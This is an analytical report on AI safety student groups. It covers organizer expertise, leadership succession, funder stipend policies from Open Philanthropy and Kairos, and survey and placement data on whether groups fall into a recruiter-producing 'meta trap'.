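A reader of the 2025 strategy thought it overemphasized graduate students. The reader said that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising over a two-year period. An organizer at the University of Chicago defended undergraduates for a different reason. They expected AI to develop more slowly than most organizers expected, and thought that giving a very junior student a first research project could bring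 a useful career forward by about a year. Georgia Tech's organizers replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who asked them for research had no exposure to it. They thought a first publication on AI safety would help such students more.

The 2025 strategy also advised organizers who do valuable research to protect their time. It argued that the most impactful careers to come out of AI safety groups had often been the organizers' own. If so, organizers who give up research to recruit are sacrificing the careers that may be their group's most valuable result. As a compromise, the strategy recommended running only activities that help the organizers' own work, such as a reading group on papers they wanted to read anyway. This is close to Williamson's 2022 advice and less demanding than Cotton-Barratt's 20% rule, because organizers study and organize in the same hours.

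One reader, who had founded an AI safety club in college, regretted much of the time it took because they thought their direct work had since achieved significantly more than their field-building. The UBC supervisor similarly recommended that AI safety researchers do research rather than facilitate, unless they could spend a Saturday helping students without hurting their work during the week. He gave up little for the program himself, since he would otherwise have worked as a teaching assistant, and a fund had turned down his application for money to do safety research.

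Some leaders of Harvard's group combined organizing with research. In summer 2024 the director and deputy director published a survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates about AI, and the deputy director worked on tests of AI models as an intern at METR. AISST (2024) listed both among its members' achievements. Leaders of a large group can therefore keep working on the subject, at least where plenty of other people can help run the group.

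### Choosing the next leader

Groups that recruit for research interest can run out of people willing to organize. A student who ran Oxford's AI safety group for a year said the group had tried to attract technical students interested in research and had not looked for people who enjoyed organizing. When it needed new leaders, it had many clever members who were mostly bad at organizing and thought research was cooler and higher status.

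The student had taken the job mainly because nobody else seemed likely to. They disliked arranging talks and logistics, but they usually did the posters, room bookings and attendance lists themselves because they hesitated to give dull tasks to friends. They felt constantly behind. The handover to the next leader went very well, which the student attributed to luck.

Williamson had warned that a group led by marketers would fill up with marketers. Oxford had the opposite problem, also because people join groups whose members resemble them. Both outcomes are bad for a group's future, but Oxford's does less harm to the field because its members were heading for the work the group existed to promote.

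The UBC founders also found it hard to identify successors, even though they knew from the beginning that they would graduate within a year. Only one participant from the first term's introductory program wanted to lead a group in the second term, fewer than they had hoped. They eventually handed the group over to people they considered capable and moved on to direct work. They had seen organizing as their own way into the field, although their survey of participants suggested it had only a modest effect on other people's plans.

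In Georgia Tech's group, experienced organizers spend their time on one-to-one conversations with promising members, while newer ones handle spreadsheets and applications as they learn about the field. Prospective organizers first do a two-week trial, which shows how reliably they work and whether they care about the mission. Each new organizer then meets with an experienced one every week or two.

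The arrangement spares experts from tasks that need no expertise, and it gives generalists a way to gain the context that employers complain they lack. Parv, one of the group's organizers, had dinner with a co-director, then got a place on Astra, and later became METR's chief of staff. He is a single example, and the group chose him as a success story, but Kairos and others wanted more generalists to be able to follow the same path.

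A group can also end because it succeeds, as the biosecurity group did when its core members left for direct work. Its organizer later proposed that groups match their activities to their members' level, so that newcomers read the basic papers together, people with some knowledge ask for feedback on their ideas, and experts keep up with one another's projects. If a group's activities advance with its founders, it gradually becomes less useful to beginners and may have nobody to replace the founders when they leave.

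The biosecurity group did very well at avoiding the meta trap. Its recruits went into biosecurity work instead of becoming recruiters, and nobody kept the group going just to have one. Closing it was sensible if most later students would have found the field anyway, or if keeping it open would have held back one of the departing members for a year. But if one or two students a year would have entered biosecurity only because of the group, losing them would soon outweigh a year of one member's time.

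Demand for such people now looks high. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, a funder's staff argue that biosecurity is probably neglected relative to AI safety, because advances in AI make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer. They credit field-building programs with much of the progress in AI safety and want similar growth in biosecurity. On that view, it matters when a campus loses its only biosecurity group.

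A group of skilled members can last. An invitation-only circle of biosecurity specialists met every Monday and eventually became the core of a larger local hub, with public talks and events for 90 people. One doctor joined the circle soon after first hearing of the subject, and later left medicine because of it. The circle seems to have survived because its members could keep attending while they did direct work, whereas students who graduate and move away usually have to stop.

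### A workshop seen from outside

Nearly all these reports come from people who ran the groups. An exception is *Are we cooked?* (2026), a blog post by a Carnegie Mellon University student who attended a workshop that the Harvard and MIT groups held in late March 2026. The student's own AI safety club seldom discussed the most extreme risks, and the student arrived sceptical that AI would transform the world within five years.

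The workshop had plenty of expertise, with speakers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR. A professor who studies the inner workings of AI models talked to the student at length and advised starting a doctorate only if there was something one felt a need to teach others. By the end, the student understood better why people expect AI to automate research soon and why some of them choose to work at the leading AI companies.

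The student also felt under pressure. Many people doubted that an academic career could have enough impact in the time left, and the student had not expected resistance to that ambition. On the second day, talks and conversations ran from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. For a couple of days afterwards the student felt oddly alone, and heard that others who attend such workshops feel the same. The student complains in the post that AI safety is "localized and hidden from the rest of the world".

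Better-informed hosts had therefore not removed the social pressure that Banerjee described at effective altruism events in 2023, but they did change how a newcomer could respond to it. Banerjee mostly nodded at ideas he had never heard of and went home convinced. The Carnegie Mellon student argued with people on the bus, thought some of their criticisms were fair, and still planned to go to graduate school. However, the student already knew something about AI and may have been readier to disagree than Banerjee was in his first year.

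### What organizers' reports can show

These reports are good evidence of what a group did and which problems its leaders noticed, because organizers know their groups better than anyone else and most of the reports are frank about mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that expertise improved results, because the groups with the most expert leaders also had the most staff and money and the most capable applicants.

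Harvard's AISST credited its members with more than 24 papers and policy works from summer 2024. Two former postdocs and a recent PhD graduate of the University of Michigan took part in about half of them. Three of the papers were about medical scans. Undergraduates led or contributed to many of the others, and one wrote a proposal for government approval of large AI projects alone. But the group acknowledged that many members arrive "equipped to contribute", and it did not say which of the works would have appeared without it.

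Georgia Tech's organizers similarly observed that almost everyone in their group who had completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had expressed interest in AI safety early on. The group may have helped these people progress faster, or it may have attracted people who would have progressed just as fast without it.

None of the groups had a control group, though several could have built a rough one. Georgia Tech turned away about 190 of its 359 applicants in 2025–26, and its leaders said they had lost several great ones in the autumn for lack of room. Comparing the rejected applicants a few years later with those who barely got in would show how much the course added. The Harvard and MIT organizers came closest to an experiment when they gave different sections different readings, but this tested the readings, not the discussion leaders.

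Most of the reports also come from selective universities, several of them in cities with many researchers. At UBC, Lucy and Josh had no interested professors or local AI safety organization, and they thought the lack of successful alumni made AI safety careers feel out of reach to their members. At the University of Buenos Aires, where a sympathetic faculty member sent emails for the organizers and came to most sessions, most participants did the reading before class, while many at Georgia Tech did not.

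## Funders' and support programs' rules for organizers

Funders' documents show little sign that they made subject knowledge a stricter condition of support after 2022. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for such knowledge when it began paying student organizers that year, and Kairos, which took over its AI safety groups in 2025, words the requirement more mildly. Students at Harvard and MIT recruited researchers to lead their discussions because they wanted to, and the documents give little reason to think that funders' demands led other groups to find better-informed leaders.

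### Funding moves to Open Philanthropy in 2022

CEA paid organizers at a small number of selected universities until 2022, when it ended the program and sent the organizers to Open Philanthropy. The head of CEA's groups team explained that the team had tried to serve these universities, new groups and city groups at once, and had done least well with the universities. Demand for basic services there had more than tripled in a year, and weekly management calls had helped less than the team hoped. In a January 2022 survey, full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's support 4.2 out of 7 on average, and other organizations' support 5.1.

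None of these reasons concerned what organizers knew about AI or any other cause. The head of the team thought someone who had run a really successful campus centre might be the right person to support advanced groups, which is a qualification in organizing.

*Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships* (Bergal and Zabel, August 2022) described Open Philanthropy's replacement, the University Group Organizer Fellowship. Students at any university could apply, and their groups no longer had to be about effective altruism but could be about AI safety, forecasting or existential risk.

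Bergal most wanted organizers to be open-minded and care about the truth, to have enough social skill not to put people off, to genuinely care about the group, and to understand its topic well "and/or" be aware of the gaps in their understanding. She treated ambition as a bonus, and thought ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the subject could be riskier than unambitious ones because they would misrepresent important ideas to more people. She also advised groups to keep a small core of members who discussed the problems in depth. The funder's view was therefore much the same as that of the critics who were complaining that year.

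An applicant who knew little but admitted it could still meet the requirement. Bergal was also more lenient if another core organizer met the standard and wanted the applicant on board, if the applicant would do operations work away from students, or if the group was somewhere remote where a better organizer was unlikely to appear. Her team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly, or 60%. She did not say how many of the other 31 had failed the knowledge requirement.

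The EA Infrastructure Fund stopped accepting most applications from university groups shortly afterwards. It had been approving just under 85% of them, and it estimated Open Philanthropy's rate at about 68%. If the two funders had similar applicants, about a fifth of the people the fund would have paid were now turned down. Two of the fund's managers thought a stricter standard was probably right, though they admitted they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy. They said the fund stopped mainly because decisions about student organizers had large effects on the movement's culture and needed a funder with time to think about them, and because their own fund had been short of staff for months.

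The change in acceptance rates is the best evidence that funding became harder to get in 2022. It is weaker evidence of how much knowledge funders required, because Open Philanthropy also judged applicants' temperament and social skills. The EA Infrastructure Fund still accepted applications from students who wanted to build skills in a cause area while at university, so a student who preferred studying to organizing could still apply for money.

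### What the stipends paid for

Organizer stipends paid more than most campus jobs. Open Philanthropy originally published its rates as full-time salaries, prorated for part-time work, and later switched to hourly rates. The table converts the salaries to hourly rates at 2,080 hours a year.

| Part-time organizers | Original full-time equivalent | Same, per hour | Hourly rate by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
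| US undergraduates | $45,000–80,000 | $22–38 | $21–27 |
| US, others | $60,000–95,000 | $29–46 | $25–32 |
| UK undergraduates | £31,800–47,800 | £15–23 | £15–19 |
| UK, others | £35,800–55,900 | £17–27 | £18–23 |

Most grants were for 15 hours a week or less. At the later rates, an American undergraduate working 15 hours a week for a 15-week semester would have received about $4,700 to $6,100. By April 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) had recommended about $5.9 million for organizers under the program.

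Zabel argued for paying organizers well. She was confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money, leaving other risks aside, if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than average. For someone who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise costs $6,750 a year, so Open Philanthropy would be paying $135,000 for each additional very strong group. The five points were hypothetical, and Zabel called the policy an experiment worth trying for a few years. The highest standard rate for undergraduates later fell to $27.

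She also wanted to make community building "a highly compelling career path". Open Philanthropy opened a second program, the Century Fellowship, partly for exceptionally strong full-time organizers, with two years of support worth more than $100,000 a year. On the forum, Bergal urged anyone who organized for more than five hours a semester to consider applying for a stipend, even if they would have done it unpaid. She thought that pay led to better work and showed other students that organizing didn't require huge sacrifices. Critics such as Banerjee, who called his own pay "outrageous", could fairly say that the funder was trying to draw people into organizing. It wanted those people to be well informed, but didn't require them to have run groups before.

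Open Philanthropy tied pay to expertise in one of its rules. Full-time organizers in the US started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, and could get up to 25% more if the work required particular technical expertise, in AI or another field. Few student groups had anyone who qualified. According to CEA (2024), effective altruism groups had only two full-time university organizers in the whole program by the end of 2024, though AI safety groups may have had more.

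Paid organizers could also spend up to 10% of their grant time learning about their group's subject, for example by reading machine learning papers. This is half of Cotton-Barratt's 20% and far less than Williamson recommended. Introductory material didn't count, so beginners, who had the most to gain from it, had to read it in their own time.

### The end of undergraduate stipends

In December 2024, Eli Rose, who was on the team that ran the fellowship, announced two changes in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024). From the new year, effective altruism groups would apply to CEA for funding, while Open Philanthropy would continue to fund AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy would also stop offering stipends to undergraduates in groups of any kind, but would still pay for food, retreats and other group expenses.

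The team moved the effective altruism groups because small grants take a lot of work to make well, and CEA was already mentoring their organizers. Rose found the decision on stipends much harder. Open Philanthropy surveyed organizers it had funded and found that stipends had on average substantively increased their motivation, their hours and their own estimates of their effectiveness. Some could not have organized at all without the money. But organizers also reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, and some organizers avoided mentioning them. Undergraduates in other fields were seldom paid for part-time organizing. Rose concluded that students who already had to explain unusual ideas about AI shouldn't also have to defend their pay.

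The surveys covered only people who had received the money, and those recipients had good reasons to say it had helped. Nobody measured whether paid groups sent more people into AI safety work than unpaid ones.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, thought the change was a mistake. He argued that if stipends were a good use of money, dropping them to look frugal would waste money. Organizers would also have a harder time explaining themselves. Instead of saying that they were paid because it was cost-effective, they would have to say that their club believed in cost-effectiveness but had made an exception because people found the pay strange. He thought people respected consistent principles more than image management.

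Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, replied that this was circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy evidently believed dropping the stipends would do more good once it counted the effect on students' impressions, so it had compromised no principle. Habryka answered that by this reasoning an organization could misdescribe its own principles whenever doing so had good effects. He added that the students whose reactions worried the funder were the ones the clubs hoped to teach about cost-effectiveness.

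A third commenter questioned Habryka's premise, arguing that paid students may do more work than volunteers without being worth the cost, especially when most other clubs rely on volunteers for the same tasks. The commenter added that pay could undercut a group whose appeal is altruistic. This is the better objection to Habryka, because the dispute depends on whether stipends put off more good students than the organizers' extra hours brought in, and nobody had those numbers.

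In 2022, Zabel expected stipends to look less odd in AI safety groups, because people associate AI with a highly paid industry and the groups don't claim to be the best use of money. But Open Philanthropy ended stipends for undergraduates organizing AI safety groups too.

Students who needed a job had the most to lose from the lack of stipends. One organizer, who ran a group alone, told CEA that a part-time grant had been the most important thing that allowed them to start it. Another reader cited a survey of 10,000 British students in which 56% of full-time undergraduates had paid work, for an average of 14.5 hours a week. Many funded organizers spent about as long on their groups, so students with jobs would struggle to do both. Others guessed that most recipients had wanted an incentive and could have managed without the money. CEA didn't know what proportion needed it. It offered no stipends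 to part-time organizers for the time being, but was considering whether to do so later.

Organizers' knowledge could have risen or fallen as a result. The undergraduates who continued unpaid might have been the ones most interested in AI safety, or the ones whose parents could afford to support them.

### Why graduate students are still paid

The original announcement ended stipends for all part-time student organizers. In January 2025 Rose corrected it to say that graduate students in groups outside effective altruism could still apply, and called the omission an oversight. He explained the difference by saying that paying graduate students for their time is less unusual, and that their time is on average worth more in other uses.

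The exception covered graduate students in any subject, so a philosophy student could receive a stipend, while an undergraduate who had published a paper on AI safety could not. Rose didn't mention knowledge, and a funder that wanted researchers to lead groups would probably not have forgotten graduate students in its first announcement. The exception therefore doesn't show a preference for expert organizers, even though a doctoral student in machine learning usually knows more about AI than a first-year undergraduate.

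The 2025 application form was no more demanding about what organizers knew. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked for a short description of the group's activities and its number of engaged members, meaning people who took part at least once every two weeks or were in a current program. No question tested an organizer's understanding, though applicants could name referees who might comment on it. Counting engaged members is better than counting sign-ups, but it still measures a group by its size.

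### What Kairos asks of organizers

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its university program and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos. It said it wanted to move small grants elsewhere and that organizers had benefited from more active support than it could give. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, promised similar amounts of funding and a largely similar bar for receiving it, with "slightly different criteria".

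They changed the practical arrangements more. A new group gets $500 to start, then draws up a budget with a mentor's help. Most groups use a card with a spending limit, whereas Open Philanthropy had paid organizers directly. Only selected graduate students may receive a stipend.

Kairos had already been mentoring organizers through a program that began in CEA's groups team, and Pathfinder combined that mentoring with the grants. Pathfinder offers several kinds of support, each with its own requirements.

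| Support | Knowledge of the subject | Experience of organizing |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy stipend, from 2022 | Strong understanding, or awareness of gaps | Not needed |
| Pathfinder Fellowship, 2025 and 2026 | Enough to explain the core concerns about AI risk to a beginner | Not needed, if the applicant plans to found a group |
| Pathfinder Support Grant, 2025 | No question about it | Usually earlier participation in Pathfinder or its predecessor |
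| Pathfinder mentor, 2025 | None stated | Typically at least a year |

*Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* gives the 2025 requirement for fellows, and Ogar (2026), in *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*, gives the same requirement for the round that closed in July 2026. Fellows must be able to explain AI safety at a basic level, so an organizer could pass without being able to judge research. But Kairos does not say, as Bergal did in 2022, that awareness of one's gaps can take the place of knowledge.

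Kairos requires every organizer who wants to take part to complete their own application, whereas under Open Philanthropy a group leader could request money for colleagues who worked less than ten hours a week. Kairos expects its application to take about an hour, and it includes written questions and recorded spoken answers. *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '25!* (2025) required one short recording, and *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) requires two. A recording is a reasonable way to find out whether someone can explain an idea without a script.

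Kairos's screening for Pathfinder is a weaker test than CEA's 2023 interviews, in which interviewers confronted applicants with counterarguments. Kairos makes most decisions without a call, and in 2026 it allowed six days between the deadline and the results. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, so long interviews with everyone would be hard to fit in.

Experienced organizers can apply for money without mentoring. In Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, they describe their role, goals and budget but don't have to demonstrate subject knowledge. Kairos also asks, presumably to decide about stipends, how many graduate students will spend at least 15 hours a week on the group, not counting time spent on research.

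### Mentors with a year of organizing

Kairos recruits mentors for organizers mainly for their experience of running groups, rather than for the expertise that organizers lack. For the first round in 2025, Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor* listed experience of organizing a university group, typically for a year or more, along with a strong interest in mentoring, reliability and good communication. Mentors held three weekly calls with an organizer for $100 and could earn a further $300 by continuing through the semester. The criteria stayed the same for the next round, for which applications closed that November.

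In the full application for that round, *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder* (2025), Kairos asked applicants which groups they had organized and what they had found hard. Applicants also recorded an answer about what an AI safety or policy group should prioritize. Kairos did not ask about research directly, though a résumé would show any research an applicant had done, and a good answer about priorities requires some idea of what the field needs.

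In practice, many mentors have worked in the field. The late 2025 version of Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* page mentioned former staff of METR, Redwood Research and the US government's AI safety institute, and the 2026 call added Anthropic. Kairos has publicized this experience as a source of career advice, but it doesn't say how many mentors have such a background or how it matches them with groups.

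Some people have been mentors and mentees in the program at the same time. That probably works well for advice on budgets and publicity, but less well for learning what researchers and policy staff lack, which was Cotton-Barratt's concern.

Kairos is now trying to start groups where nobody has applied. Chin and Rodskog (2026) described a Kairos-funded project to do this in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*. They counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities and set out to find suitable students at the others. In a short call, they assess each candidate's commitment to the mission, knowledge of the AI safety field, initiative and free time. They then help candidates find co-founders and apply to Pathfinder.

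Knowledge is therefore one of four considerations in a program meant to create more groups. Chin and Rodskog asked people to have "a low bar" for referring candidates, but did not apply that bar when selecting founders. They offered some new groups experienced organizers who would take over part of the work, which could leave founders more time to study. But they also expected that founders would find it frightening to trust their own knowledge enough to lead a group, usually alone. A student in that position may need an expert more than another organizer.

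### How much the rules account for

The formal rules probably had a modest effect on organizers' knowledge. Open Philanthropy and CEA refused some applicants, CEA most often for weak understanding. This may have kept out some of the least informed leaders. But Open Philanthropy had its requirement from the beginning, so the requirement cannot explain why some groups later had more knowledgeable leaders than other groups had in 2022. None of these funders required research experience.

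Decisions made at least partly for other reasons may have done more to bring in knowledgeable organizers. Once Open Philanthropy agreed to fund groups focused only on AI safety, a student interested in machine learning could run one instead of a general effective altruism group that also covered global health and animal welfare. Zabel's team believed that groups were strongest when their organizers knew and cared about the subject, and hoped that supporting more kinds of groups would lead to more like this. The decision was partly about expertise, but it added no new test for organizers. Keeping stipends for graduate students after 2024 also made it easier for people with more training to organize, though Rose gave other reasons for keeping them.

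On the other hand, Kairos wants many more groups, and each needs a leader. Since early 2026 it has also put more effort into generalists, including through the Generator Residency.

The clearest increases in expertise came from the groups' own choices. Organizers at Harvard and MIT recruited doctoral students to lead discussions a few months after Open Philanthropy opened its program, although the program did not call for this. Georgia Tech's organizers also chose on their own to focus on graduate students.

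## Survey and placement data on where members and organizers went

A student group succeeds if some of its members are doing useful AI safety work a few years later. Having better-informed organizers matters to the extent that it raises that number. Few people have tracked members or organizers for that long. Open Philanthropy has the most data and has published some of its findings.

### The funder's surveys

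In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team asked a few hundred people what had led them into work on global catastrophic risks. Bergal published the main result of the 2023 round in March 2026. The 329 respondents included staff of AI companies and of research, policy and field-building organizations, as well as people early in their careers who seemed promising. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting answers.

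University groups appeared in 82 answers (25%), more than any other influence, followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Yudkowsky's writing (11%). Most of these influences date from 2020 to 2022, the years the critics complained about. So the groups mattered to many people who later did AI safety work, even though the groups' leaders often lacked depth. The answers don't show how much the organizers themselves contributed, because someone who first read Ord in a reading group could reasonably name the group, the book or both.

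Bergal warned that the team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building, and that people may have thought of Open Philanthropy's grantees because Open Philanthropy was asking. She gave no response rate. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem for the dispute about organizers. The team asked only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so the result doesn't show what share of group members got that far. The sample also included staff of field-building organizations, so if a student group had turned someone into a full-time recruiter, that person's answer would count in the group's favour, even though a critic would see that outcome as evidence of the meta trap.

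Open Philanthropy has made stronger claims with less published support. When Rose announced the end of undergraduate stipends in December 2024, he wrote that organizing "really moves the needle" on graduates taking jobs with altruistic impact. He cited the team's historical data and more recent evaluation work but gave no figures. Open Philanthropy again called student groups extremely impactful when it handed them to Kairos in 2025. Habryka recalled that its staff used to tell him university groups were substantially more cost-effective than most other grants. Both announcements gave organizers unwelcome or unsettling news, so some praise was to be expected, and outsiders cannot check the evaluation.

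### A before-and-after survey in British Columbia

The UBC group also published a small survey. Its founders had hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety in the first year. Instead, about 50 people took part in its programs, more than 150 joined its online chat, and the leadership team grew to 12.

In the first semester, Lucy and Josh asked participants in the technical introductory program to rate their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." Participants answered anonymously after the first and seventh sessions. The program had admitted 32 people.

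| | Session 1 | Session 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 22 | 16 |
| Share of those admitted | 69% | 50% |
| Mean rating | 3.41 | 3.69 |
| Median rating | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The small rise in the mean may not reflect any change of mind. Suppose the 16 people who answered at the end had all answered at the start and had given the same ratings both times. The first 22 ratings add up to about 75 and the last 16 to about 59, so the six people who stopped answering would have averaged about 2.7 in the first session. Losing these six less enthusiastic participants would by itself produce the whole increase.

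Josh had expected more, because he believed that students put so little thought into their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would move many of them. He took the survey as evidence against this. Besides students feeling that the jobs were out of reach, he suspected financial or family pressure, and he thought that people often need months or years to take the arguments fully seriously. Members' use of their spare time fits his view. The group invited the introductory participants to do a project over the mid-semester break, and nobody did one. Two people came to a later one-day project event, which the group had scheduled for the week before final exams.

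But Lucy and Josh knew of about seven former participants who were working in AI safety. That is about 14% of 50 in roughly a year, and the founders' goal had been for at least four people to be doing such work because of the group within two years. They guessed that the group had influenced some of the seven. Even if it caused only two of those careers, it raised its participants' chance of entering the field by about four percentage points. In the earlier invented example, an effect of that size would justify a year of most organizers' time. Stated intentions and later jobs therefore give different impressions of the same group, since a survey of the average member can easily miss a large effect on two people.

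### What became of organizers and members

Nobody has published a follow-up of a whole group of former student organizers. CEA's interviews with people who had left community building covered professionals, mostly from city and national groups. The closest substitute is Bergal's essay, which gives career histories of nine people she considered to be doing impactful work, five of whom had helped run or build a student group.

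| Person | Part in a student group | Work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Wu | Directed Harvard's AI safety group | Alignment work at OpenAI |
| Catherine Brewer | Helped run programs for Oxford's effective altruism group | AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving |
| Ryan Kidd | Co-organized a group at the University of Queensland during a physics doctorate | Directs MATS |
| Rachel Weinberg | Started a group at her university | Field-building projects, after founding a conference on AI |
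| Aric Floyd | Helped with community building at MIT | Presents videos about AI |

Only Wu clearly went into object-level technical work. MATS has trained hundreds of researchers, so Kidd's career is a poor example for critics who might conclude that organizers get stuck in meta work. Bergal said she had cherry-picked these people to some extent, so the table can't show what usually happens to organizers.

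The histories are more useful for what people said they would have done otherwise. Wu thought that students in the Harvard group had made a big difference by urging him to apply for programs. Brewer guessed that without friends at Oxford, it would have taken about six months longer to start taking AI safety seriously, though the earlier start also led to a summer research fellowship. An organizer who brings forward a ten-year career by six months has added far less than one who creates the whole career, but both count as one placement.

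Kairos counted placements across its programs by having an AI agent search for everyone in its historical records, then having staff check each match by hand. Staff found around 80 people in full-time jobs at organizations they regarded as committed to AI safety. They called the estimate conservative and believed, partly from surveys before and after the programs, that a large fraction of these careers were mainly due to Kairos. The total combines student organizers from Pathfinder with research trainees from SPAR, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 80 had been organizers, or whether they were doing research or recruiting.

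Groups' own lists have the same gap. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative had 15 or more placements among its 50 to 100 active members in 2025–26, which it called an outlier year. The placements included research programs, a state legislature and a think tank in Washington. The group still struggled to involve graduates of its introductory course in research unless they joined the organizing team. Organizers helped some graduates draft research ideas and offered to contact mentors for them, but none of them pursued a project independently. In this group, organizing seems to have gone together with progress towards research, perhaps because joining the team helped people or because the keenest people joined.

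Better-funded programs have trouble tracking people too. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes a survey from the third quarter of 2025 of 123 former participants from all MATS rounds, about as many people as a single round now admits. It describes the sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats their views of how much MATS helped as opinions rather than estimates of its effect. Data on introductory courses mostly covers participants' plans. In *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, the vast majority of 61 respondents to a survey about the online course AGI Safety Fundamentals said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship. Only two planned to apply for funding. The survey was announced on LessWrong, so it probably reached readers who were already interested, and it did not record whether respondents found a position.

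### Career plans and staff counts

Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* asked 3,567 people about their main strategy for having an impact through their careers. Research was the most common answer, at 20.6%, and another 19.6% were still deciding. Fewer than 10% chose community building, whereas if effective altruism had fallen into the meta trap, an unusually large share of its members should have wanted careers in it. More engaged respondents were much more likely to choose either research or community building.

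In the 2024 round, which had 2,078 respondents, about 6% planned to do community building (5% of men and 8.5% of women). Among highly engaged respondents, 7.2% planned to do community building and 22.1% research. The change since 2022 is hard to judge because that year's figure, "fewer than 10%", could mean 6% or 9%. The survey's response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many effective altruists there are. Undergraduates had fallen to less than a tenth of respondents by 2024, and students who join an AI safety group without an interest in effective altruism would rarely take the survey.

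Field-wide staff counts don't list recruiters separately. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 100 on policy and other non-technical work. For 2025, it estimated about 600 and 500. It based each organization's count on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and described the final figures as intuitive guesses.

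The lists have no category for field-building. The technical total includes 20 people at MATS, 18 at Constellation, 10 at a London research hub, and 5 at Harvard's student group, who together make up about 9% of the 604 technical staff. BlueDot, Kairos and 80,000 Hours appear in neither list. The lists therefore count some field-building as research and leave out much of the rest, so the ratio of recruiters to researchers could have doubled or halved without changing the totals.

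Even the growth is uncertain, because the 2025 count included more organizations than the 2022 one. A reader also noticed that estimates for earlier years had consistently risen when revised, and calculated that the latest numbers may be 50–100% too low if the pattern continues. The faster growth in policy work, which is also object-level, is probably real, since the number of researchers Google Scholar lists under AI governance rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300.

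Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, still funds meta work. A 2015 estimate put meta work at under 5% of effective altruism's resources. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million, and its 11 staff made up a third of the funder's AI grantmaking staff. The comparison is loose because the recent money also pays for research training at MATS. Bergal wants meta work's share to grow. She thinks many people whom research and policy organizations are now hiring would do more good by founding organizations that recruit and train others.

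### The five symptoms

The table gives the best measure found for each symptom of the meta trap.

| Symptom | Best measure | Direction since 2022 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits mostly become recruiters | Share of effective altruists planning careers in community building | Flat or slightly down | Weak |
| Leaders cannot explain or judge the work | None repeated over time | Unknown | Not measured |
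| The group counts its success in growth | Results that groups choose to report | Towards placements in some AI safety groups | Weak |
| Able people stay in organizing and do not build skills | None for student organizers | Unknown | Anecdotes only |
| The group puts off the people most wanted | Dropout from technical courses | No visible change | Very weak |

The first measure covers the plans of a whole movement, most of whose members are no longer students. The right measure would be the share of a group's recruits who go on to do nothing but organize. UBC's founders had trouble finding new discussion leaders, which suggests that its recruits were not eager to become recruiters, even though the group had 12 leaders and knew of only seven people working in the field.

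Measuring whether organizers came to understand the work better would require giving them the same test in 2022 and 2026. CEA questioned applicants in interviews and Kairos collects recorded explanations, but their standards differ and neither has published how many people pass. Doctoral students led discussions at Harvard and MIT, but it is unknown how common such leaders became elsewhere.

AI safety groups have shifted their reporting a little from attendance toward placements. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, an early account from the group that later ran short of organizers, listed 65 sign-ups for its course and audiences of 24 to 73 at nine talks. It also mentioned that at least two people who first encountered AI safety at its events that spring had gone on to a research bootcamp by summer. Georgia Tech's latest retrospective opens with placements. The difference is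 partly because a new group has no former members to place. General effective altruism groups may have moved the other way. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* presented growth of 20–25% at every level of engagement in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%, as the year's main achievement.

The evidence about people who stay in organizing is mostly indirect. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now begin to have an impact within about five to nine months, compared with one to three years when Kairos started. Some have dropped out of university to do so. For Pathfinder, "most promising" means roughly the top 30%, so the estimate could be this short even if the other 70% spent years on organizing tasks such as making posters and booking rooms.

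Nobody has measured which people the groups put off. Technical courses lost about half of their participants at Harvard and MIT in 2022 and at Georgia Tech in 2025–26, but these are different universities, and a student who leaves may have found a better use for the time. In Open Philanthropy's survey, paid organizers reported that other students disapproved of the stipends, but this is only the organizers' perception. Finding out would require someone from outside the group to interview people who left and people who never came.

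### Other changes since 2022

Even if every symptom had clearly improved, organizers' expertise would be only one possible cause, because public interest in AI also rose greatly. Applications to SPAR more than doubled within six months in 2026, and many applicants to Kairos's programs mentioned recent news about AI. A group recruiting from a larger and more worried pool of students will place more of them even if its organizers know no more than before.

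Research programs also expanded, so a student who couldn't have found a place in 2022 might have found one in 2026. This raises the number of placements and lowers the share of members who organize because they have no other option. It also makes research more visible on campus. Kairos instead attributed people's quicker moves into the field to a stronger sense of urgency about AI.

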